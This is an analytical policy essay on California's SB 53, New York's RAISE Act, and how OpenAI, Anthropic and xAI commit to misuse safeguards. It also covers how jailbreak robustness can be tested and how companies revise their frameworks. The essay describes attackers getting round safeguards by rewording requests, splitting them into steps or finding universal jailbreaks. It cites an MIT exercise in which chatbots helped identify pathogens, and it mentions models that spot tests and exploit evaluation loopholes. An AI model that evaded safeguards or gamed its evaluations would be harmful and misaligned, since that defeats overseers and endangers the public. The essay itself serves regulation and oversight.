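Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that produce evidence, such as publication by developers, access for outside researchers and reports of harm. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists risk mitigation and pre-release assessments among the areas the working group wanted developers to be open about. On this reasoning, a transparency law is a first step that gives later lawmakers the facts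 they need to write better rules.

The group did not oppose binding standards in general. Its examples of rules that served both innovation and public trust include building codes and seat belt requirements, which involve much more than publishing a plan. But engineers can crash a car to see whether the belt holds, whereas misuse safeguards have to hold against people who search for their weaknesses.

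### How SB 53 took shape

Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. California Legislature committee analyses from July and September 2025 show how the bill changed over the summer.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Describe them in "specific detail" | Describe the approach to them, and comply with the framework |
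| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons | No ban and no specific duty to give reasons |
| Tests | Keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | State how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Publish summaries of the assessments and results |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | From 2030, under a committee amendment | None |

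SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The July rule only required a developer releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk to explain why it was doing so and what the limits of its assessments were. By September, lawmakers had dropped that requirement too.

According to the September analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and several business associations wanted amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They strengthened the bill in one respect. While the July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, the final text added an explicit duty to comply with them. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits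 could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

New York also narrowed its bill before enacting it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also appears to have contained a ban, much like SB 1047's, on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act does not penalise releasing a dangerous model as such.

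That ban would not have set a numeric target either. In both states, the stronger proposals left courts to decide what "reasonable" meant, and the final laws removed even that standard. The rest of the explanation must depend on whether a required level of robustness would have worked.

### How robust are current safeguards?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the success rate of attacks on safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high. Developers still could not fully prevent their systems from giving even well-known and obviously harmful help, such as instructions for committing crimes. Users sometimes got around the safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps that looked harmless on their own.

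Each layer of safeguards has different weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues rate input and output filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks still defeat them. Training a model on examples of attacks makes it more resistant, but not reliably. Monitoring helps developers cut off malicious users, but some misuse is hard to spot, and strict enforcement can also affect legitimate safety research.

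The California Legislature analysis gave lawmakers a more vivid example, a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students took less than an hour to get round several chatbots' safeguards and identify four potential pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Because of its age, the exercise provides little evidence about current safeguards, and it did not test whether the students could have made any of the pathogens. But a safeguard that fails that quickly is clearly weak, even without a precise metric.

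### What a test can prove

A performance standard needs a test that separates adequate safeguards from inadequate ones. For rare failures, this takes more testing than one might expect.

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, a safeguard that fails on 0.1 percent of them has about an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,000 attempts (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). One person could make that many attempts with a program, or 100 people could make 20 each. Account bans would probably stop the one person more easily than the group.

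Suppose a regulator tests a safeguard 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. But it cannot rule out a rate just under that, which would still give an attacker with 2,000 attempts a very good chance of success.

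To keep that attacker's chance below 5 percent, the failure rate would have to be under about 0.0026 percent. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 117,000 attempts without a failure. An automated test could make that many attempts, but a team of human specialists could not.

A test that allowed no failures would also reject most safeguards with only half the permitted failure rate, since such a safeguard would fail at least once in 117,000 attempts about 78 percent of the time. The regulator could permit a few failures, but it would then need an even longer test to be equally confident.

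### Attackers who learn

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Neither assumption holds for real attackers, which sometimes helps the developer. For example, a person who pastes the same rejected request 2,000 times gains much less than the formula implies.

A skilled attacker uses each refusal as a clue to what the classifier looks for, then rewords her request and tries again. Her chance of success rises as she learns. If she finds a universal jailbreak on her 400th attempt, most of her next 1,600 attempts may succeed, and she can share the method with people who have no skill. An average failure rate of 0.1 percent, measured before she started, would have been almost no use in predicting this.

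A test of 3,000 jailbreak attempts might consist of 30 techniques, each applied to 100 harmful requests. If success depends mainly on the technique, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. If none of the techniques works, the test shows only that fewer than about 10 percent of such techniques would work. Even that assumes the 30 are a fair sample of what attackers will use, but testers naturally start with the techniques they already know.

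A regulator could instead require a safeguard to withstand a skilled team's search for a universal jailbreak for a minimum number of hours. This would fit the threat better because it measures the effort needed for the first breakthrough. But the result would also depend on who is on the team, what tools they have and how much they already know about the system, so two competent teams could report very different times for the same safeguard.

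### Other arguments against a performance standard

Neither measure reflects how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users. A developer could reduce its attack success rate to nearly zero by refusing every question about biology. A sensible standard would also need a limit on wrongful refusals, and regulators would have to decide how to balance the two limits.

The danger of a safeguard failure also depends on what the model can do. A 1 percent failure rate matters little if the model provides no more information than a textbook, but a great deal if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A single cap on attack success would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard could account for this difference.

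Attacks also change quickly. A safeguard that passes in January may fail in March because of a newly published technique, even if the developer has changed nothing. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the developer is then in breach and how long it has to fix the safeguard. A standard that applied only on the day of release would not cover most of the time that people use the model.

A fixed test also gives developers a reason to prepare for it specifically. If the state published its harmful requests, a company could train its classifiers to recognise them and score well without blocking much else. Keeping the requests secret would help, but officials would have to protect them and keep writing new ones. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a weaker objection to testing misuse safeguards, because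 the evidence is mostly about hidden capabilities and unwanted behaviour, and a separate classifier is less likely to behave this way.

Finally, regulators know less about safeguards than the companies do. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well different mitigations work. Regulators could therefore easily set the wrong level. A requirement that was too strict would push developers towards blocking harmless questions, and one that was too lenient would give official approval to weak safeguards.

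### The case for a minimum

These objections are strong against a precise number fixed permanently in statute, but weaker against a low minimum that an agency can revise. Regulators do not need to distinguish a 0.1 percent failure rate from a 0.2 percent one to identify a safeguard that a student can defeat in an hour.

A required minimum would also target the weakest safeguards, where improvement matters most because attackers can choose among models and tend to pick the one that is easiest to misuse. Suppose four developers each have safeguards that take specialists 200 hours to break, and a fifth has safeguards that take one hour. If the four doubled their figure to 400 hours, an attacker would still choose the fifth developer's model. Raising the fifth developer's figure to 50 hours would do more good, but SB 53 gives that developer no clear legal reason to improve.

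A required minimum would only help prevent misuse of the models the law covers. An attacker could switch to a model from a smaller or foreign developer, which is a version of Newsom's point about size. He could also download a model with public weights and remove its safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how well anyone can protect such models. How much a minimum achieves therefore depends on how far other models lag behind the covered ones.

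A required standard would also make developers' safeguards easier to compare. Developers vary widely in how much they say about their safeguards, and even those that publish attack success rates measure them in different ways. If every large developer had to pass the same test, customers and officials could see how comfortably each one passed.

A performance standard would also make a breach easier to prove. The attorney general may need evidence from inside the company to show that a developer has broken its own framework, whereas the state could show that a safeguard fails a set test by testing the product that customers use. If the limit were 1 percent and the official test found 8 percent, the state would not need to argue about what "appropriate" means. Outside researchers could run similar checks if the law protected them from account bans and lawsuits, and Bommasani and colleagues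 recommend safe harbours for third-party evaluators.

The lack of an accepted metric can also be a reason to set some kind of standard, because companies have little reason to agree on a common test while nobody requires one. If lawmakers wait for an accepted metric before they require any measurement, they may wait a long time. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks typically do not.

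### Requiring a test without a pass mark

Lawmakers could require a test procedure without setting a pass mark, which is a middle option between a numeric limit and a plan that developers write themselves. SB 1047 contained a modest version of this. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could enable a critical harm, and to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers would still have chosen the tests themselves, so two developers' results might not have been comparable.

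A stronger transparency law would specify how developers must test their safeguards. It could set the types of harmful request, the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the grading method, along with a matching test of how often the safeguard refuses harmless questions. Every large developer would then run these tests and report the results. A bad score would not be illegal, but customers would see it, and a legislature that later wanted to set a minimum would know what existing safeguards can achieve.

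Under this approach, developers could still train their models to score well on the test procedure, although they would have somewhat less reason to without a pass mark. Publishing comparable scores would also help attackers choose which model to try first. The state could reduce that danger by receiving the results privately and publishing them after the developer has had time to fix any weaknesses.

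Lawmakers could also combine a test with a duty of care. Courts would presume that a developer that passed a recognised test had acted reasonably, while one that failed would have to justify releasing the model. Courts would still judge unusual cases, so a poorly chosen threshold would do less damage than it would as an absolute limit. But this approach needs a general duty of care, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not contain.

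The European Union has put more emphasis on process. According to Bengio and colleagues, the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice guides developers of the most advanced models on evaluations, risk mitigation and incident reporting, to help them comply with the AI Act.

SB 53 requires less measurement than SB 1047 did, because it dropped the duty to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. This weakens one of the working group's reasons for favouring transparency, which was that it would produce evidence for later rules. A future legislature that wants to set a minimum level of robustness will have comparable results only if developers volunteer them or New York's office uses its rulemaking power to demand them.

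## What do developers' published frameworks promise about misuse safeguards?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require misuse safeguards to meet a set level of robustness, so what the states can enforce depends largely on what each developer has promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025.

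A developer can promise a measurable result, such as a model that answers fewer than 5 percent of a fixed set of dangerous questions. It can also promise a procedure, such as bringing in outside testers before each release, or only a judgement, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and xAI now promise a judgement on the most important question, whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. xAI's framework had a numeric ceiling when SB 53 took effect, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits it.

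### Which document the law enforces

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two documents about catastrophic risk, one written for regulators and an older one adopted voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) released its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and presents it as the framework that the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023.

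California's SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names that document as its framework under the law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken the law.

The attorney general could reply that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI states that they "together describe" its practices, and a court might agree. The state could also rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, although the good-faith defence makes that argument harder.

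### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI first tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate how much it could help a determined attacker. It then decides whether the model has reached a High or Critical level of capability. Two of the three areas it tracks are mainly about misuse, and the third is AI that speeds up AI research.

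| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
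| What OpenAI promises to do | Put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model, and secure the model against theft | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Suppose OpenAI finds that a new model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. That puts the model at the High level, so OpenAI must have adequate misuse safeguards before it sells access to the public. Its staff list the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and set an "efficacy threshold". They put the results in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then recommends whether to release the model, and the company's top leadership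 decides.

The efficacy threshold is the closest thing in the process to a performance standard. OpenAI could decide, for example, that expert testers must fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. But the framework does not contain the thresholds, and OpenAI does not promise to publish them. It could require 200 hours for one model and 20 for the next without changing its public commitment. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says they are not a definitive checklist.

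The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism. It favors the 2025 version's structure over its predecessor's, but objects that the safeguards sections do not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because requiring some working safeguard before release does rule out releasing a High model with none. But an outsider cannot tell from that requirement how good the safeguard has to be.

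OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and announce the change, which outsiders can at least look for.

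In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level.

The strictest promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be that it will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it could shorten the halt by writing it quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August, OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework.

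### What OpenAI promises under SB 53

The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework sets its thresholds close to the law's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

It also replaces the two capability levels with three tiers. For biological and cyber risks, Tier 2 closely matches High and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, tailored to the model's capability and how the company will release it, rather than a particular set of safeguards for each tier. Reaching Tier 3 no longer triggers an automatic halt. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve further development, internal use and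 release. If not, it will not release the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI's framework does not give a number for acceptable risk, so the company can lower its standard without changing the text. Suppose one safety team believes a 2 percent jailbreak rate is too high for a Tier 2 model, and a year later its successors accept 6 percent. Both decisions comply with the framework as long as each team concluded that the risk was acceptable.

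The framework does contain some procedures that an investigator could check. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to include foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, though this written justification is internal. If the company wrote that its case depended on an output classifier catching nearly all requests about pathogens, and later found that the classifier missed a third of them, the justification would be strong evidence against continuing as before.

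OpenAI treats outside testing as optional, writing that it "may solicit" input from external experts, which can include testing the safeguards of models that approach a new tier. That wording may be enough to satisfy SB 53's item on third parties, and it would be very hard to break, because it allows OpenAI to consult nobody.

### Anthropic's general standard and detailed plans

Anthropic's best-known commitment on misuse comes from earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models with dangerous enough capabilities had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. In its report on applying that standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic quotes the requirement that safeguards make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

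This is more demanding than "appropriate" because it specifies an attacker who keeps trying. But it does not state how long the attacker persists, how skilled she is, or how often she may succeed, so a test could inform a judgement about whether safeguards meet it but could not settle the question.

Anthropic narrowed the standard when it applied it. Its ASL-3 measures concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to keep users from learning single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. So a researcher who got one dangerous answer out of the model would not have shown a breach. Even a universal jailbreak would have been ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic expected people to discover new jailbreaks and could have replied that it had planned for this and was repairing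 the weakness.

These limits are reasonable because universal jailbreaks are the greater danger. Stating the limits also helps readers, who might otherwise take "robust" to mean that the safeguards never fail.

Anthropic has described its actual safeguards in much more detail than its standard. Anthropic (2026), a page that records the history of the policy, still carries the company's plans from October 2024 for four layers of protection:

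- access controls, with vetting for users who need looser safeguards;
- classifiers that check requests and answers in real time;
- slower, more thorough classifiers that review exchanges afterwards;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers.

A later Anthropic document describes similar measures in operation. According to the document, Anthropic also rewards people who report universal jailbreaks and uses contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

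Anthropic explicitly called the four-layer plan "non-binding", although it would make a good set of enforceable promises because an investigator could check whether each layer was running. OpenAI's appendix of examples has much the same status. Both companies keep their commitments general and put the specifics in material that doesn't commit them. Rapid changes in methods are a good reason to do this, but it also fits the incentive SB 53 creates to use vague wording.

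Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by late May. The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic now issues Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, may request outside review of the Risk Reports. These commitments are procedural. Outsiders can see whether a report has appeared, but how much they learn about misuse safeguards depends on what Anthropic puts in it.

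### xAI's ceiling of one in twenty

xAI went further than either company in one respect. Its framework of 30 December 2025, which xAI (2025) stated was in compliance with SB 53, set a number. With the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, xAI had built a private benchmark, a fixed set of test questions about biology and chemistry. Some of the questions were harmless and others were restricted. Its condition for releasing a model was that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

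This was a performance standard that xAI set for itself, and the duty to follow a published framework made it enforceable on 1 January 2026. If xAI had released a model that answered 12 of 100 restricted questions, the attorney general could have cited the 12 percent rate as a breach.

The ceiling was still weak protection against jailbreaks, because xAI did not specify whether the test included attempts to get round the safeguards or only plain questions. Suppose the benchmark had 200 restricted questions and the model answered 4 of them when asked plainly. Its rate would be 2 percent, well within the limit. A universal jailbreak might get 190 of the 200 answered, but the model would still pass if nobody had tried that jailbreak in the test.

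An average can also hide a failure on one topic. xAI restricted several stages of weapons work, including planning, evading supply controls, acquiring materials and carrying out laboratory methods. A model could refuse nearly every question about the first three but freely answer those about one laboratory method. If that method made up 4 percent of the questions, the model would pass, even though an attacker might need help with only that step.

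The ceiling covered only biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found the models less capable than a human professional. xAI set no similar ceiling on wrongful refusals.

xAI also left itself a way out. It wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might sometimes outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark". It gave the example of a model with dangerous cyber abilities that it released to trusted defenders. A company that had exceeded the biology ceiling could have tried to use the same clause, so even this promise was less firm than its number suggested.

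Nobody outside xAI could check the score because the benchmark was private. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, even if the claim is true. They accept that tests of a model's outputs are often good enough for a specified kind of robustness, and their main criticism is of claims that a model has no hidden objectives. xAI's ceiling was a claim that output tests could check, but it was fragile because outsiders could not repeat the test. Publishing the questions would have made the test easier to game, so xAI would have done better to give the benchmark to a trusted outside tester.

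The xAI framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no numeric ceiling. The company now promises to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable" (xAI, 2026). The framework refers to tiers for each category of risk but does not set them out. Two consecutive sentences about how xAI weighs the remaining risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does have tiers. One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used a common source.

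The new version is better in some ways. In it, xAI acknowledges that advanced models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks, describes filters, monitoring and tests against public and non-public jailbreaks as defences, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But the company also removed its only measurable target for misuse safeguards.

### How outside graders scored the frameworks

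Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

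Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The part on "risk treatment" is the most relevant to misuse safeguards. It covers whether a company specifies its mitigations in advance and checks over time that they still work. These mitigations include filters and usage monitoring to prevent misuse, and security to prevent model theft. The median score was 21 percent, while a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 54 percent. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, without new research.

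Stelling and colleagues want companies to commit that if a model reaches a set level on a measure of danger, its safeguards will meet a set level on a measure of effectiveness. A company might promise, for example, to release a model that outperforms most virologists on a laboratory test only if a skilled red team has failed to find a universal jailbreak in 300 hours. OpenAI's High level provides the danger threshold for such a promise, but the company does not publish its threshold for safeguard effectiveness.

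Defining how much risk they would tolerate, which these decisions depend on, was among the companies' weakest areas. All twelve scored below 25 percent on it, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. They concluded that the frameworks were better suited to improving a company's own practice than to holding it accountable.

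The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company with excellent classifiers and a vague framework would score badly. The scoring criteria also come from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and other researchers might weight them differently. But the finding that matters most for SB 53 does not depend on the exact percentages. If a framework does not make clear what the company will do, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the company failed to follow it.

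The study appeared in December 2025, before OpenAI's new framework and both xAI versions discussed above. A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), suggests the basic problem remains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits.

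Companies wrote more when they knew they would have to publish, which is mildly encouraging for transparency laws, but it is less clear that they promised more. The EU's requirements were approaching at the same time and may partly explain why they wrote more.

### What a system card has to disclose

A framework sets out what a company will do, and a system card or transparency report describes what it did for a particular model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests, its evaluations of dangerous capabilities and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model above the High level, it must also publish "information about safeguards". OpenAI may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

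OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report must also include details of how well each safeguard works, an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. This is what outside readers would most want to know about a misuse safeguard, but OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish it.

Suppose a system card for a High model states that outside experts tested its biological safeguards and that no universal jailbreak remained at release. The statement sounds reassuring, and it could satisfy OpenAI's published commitment. But it leaves out four facts that determine how much it is worth:

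- **Number of attempts.** Ten people working for an afternoon and fifty people working for a month could both have produced this result.
- **Attackers' skill.** Virologists with no experience of jailbreaking might miss weaknesses that an experienced red-teamer would find in an hour.
- **Failures found.** If the testers found nine universal jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired all nine, there is probably a tenth. If they found none, the safeguard is probably stronger.
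- **Version tested.** OpenAI might have adjusted the classifier after the test to reduce wrongful refusals, so customers would be using a safeguard that nobody had attacked.

An attacker couldn't learn how to get past the safeguard from any of these facts, so a developer would have little excuse for redacting them. Redacting a description of the nine jailbreaks would be easier to justify, at least until the repairs had proved reliable, because an attacker could use it.

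Even a full list of failures would be hard to compare across companies. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity, and it has proposed one. Jailbreaks vary from those that unlock only minor misbehaviour to those that unlock a wide range of dangerous help, so readers would learn very little from a card that reported "three jailbreaks" without specifying which kind they were.

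### What would prove a breach?

The practical test of each promise is whether some fact would show that the developer had broken it, and who could find that fact.

| Promise | Kind | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025: answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Result | A released model that scored 5 percent or more on xAI's private benchmark |
| xAI, June 2026: proceed only if risks are "determined to be acceptable" | Judgement | A release with no such determination, or against one |
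| xAI, June 2026: assess risks fully at least once a year | Procedure | A year with no full assessment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: halt development at the Critical level until a standard exists | Procedure | Continued development of a Critical model before OpenAI had specified the standard |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: no release if remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Judgement | A release after the company had concluded that the risk was too high |
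| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: document why risks are acceptable | Procedure | No such document |
| Anthropic, earlier ASL-3 standard: "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse | Judgement | No single fact, though repeated universal jailbreaks would be evidence |

Anthropic's own history shows that a breach of a precise procedure is much easier to recognise than a failure to keep safeguards "sufficient". In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk, but nobody could dispute that it had happened.

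But a developer could follow precise procedures, completing every evaluation on time, and still release a model with weak safeguards. A useful promise is precise about something that matters, such as a minimum amount of skilled red-teaming on the exact version that customers will use. A developer could make that promise without guaranteeing the outcome, and an investigator could check it against invoices, test logs and software records.

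Nearly all the facts in the table are internal to the company. A researcher who publishes a universal jailbreak the day after a release shows that the safeguard can fail, but not that the company failed to assess the risk or that its leaders thought the risk unacceptable. To prove that a company broke a commitment that depends on its own judgement, the attorney general would probably need to show that someone responsible for the decision had concluded in an internal message that the safeguards were inadequate, and that the company released the model anyway.

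## Can a developer weaken its own commitments?

A developer that is about to break a commitment can usually change it instead. SB 53 lets a large frontier developer rewrite its framework at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The RAISE Act will allow the same in New York from January 2027.

### The 30-day rule

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the modified version and a justification, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law does not define "material", so the developer initially decides whether a change counts. The law also sets no test for the justification, so a company could presumably justify a change by saying that its competitors had released similar models.

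Suppose a developer's framework commits it to withholding any model for which outside testers find a universal jailbreak, and the testers find one a week before launch. On Monday, the company amends the framework to require only a review by senior managers in such cases. The managers conduct the review on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday. The release complies with the amended framework, although it would have violated the original. If the company had released the model before amending the framework, the release would still count as a violation.

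The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so the public might not see the new wording until almost a month after the release. The attorney general could argue that the old promise binds the company until it publishes the new version. That seems the better reading, since SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow the same document, but only a court could settle the question. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would also limit what the company could say in the meantime.

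New York's amended act has the same 30-day rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's new office, DIGIT, could perhaps use its rulemaking power to make developers send it each new version of their safety frameworks with the changes marked. It would have more trouble imposing a waiting period before a change takes effect, because the act lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

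### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still pledged "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general pledge and kept a duty to delay that applies only in certain competitive situations.

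Even under version 2.2, weak misuse safeguards would not have stopped training, because the detailed rules tied a pause in training to security against theft. They affected release instead. The table shows how the rules for misuse safeguards changed.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that helps people with basic technical training make weapons | Safeguards must be robust to persistent attempts at misuse (ASL-3) | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first set |
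| Model that substantially helps expert teams | A stronger ASL-4 standard, which Anthropic had not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| If the safeguards fall short | Find interim measures that give the same assurance, or withdraw the model | Discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report |

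The new commitment on classifiers is arguably an improvement. Anthropic's first classifiers are a fixed baseline, so a tester could attack the old and new versions and compare how long each takes to break. But the company no longer promises to withdraw a model whose safeguards fail. For models that help expert teams, it now recommends that the whole industry make its safeguards strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably, though it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

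Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic also says in the new policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

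These reasons apply better to future models than to current misuse safeguards. Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost, and credited the old policy with pushing it to develop better input and output classifiers. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, but it suggests a firm requirement can improve safeguards.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Defenders replied that the old pledge was impractical. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors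 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and it made the change before it had to decide whether to pause work on a particular model. That was more candid than quietly amending the policy in the week of a launch. But a pledge to pause is mainly useful when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected to be in that situation.

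SB 53 probably did not apply to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. The new policy leaves the law's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks", so rewriting it did not by itself modify the framework that Anthropic presents as the one the law requires. Anthropic still published its reasons for the rewrite on the day the new policy took effect.

By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to disclose, at a high level, when it has redacted a public Risk Report. But Version 3.4 also lets the company show the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

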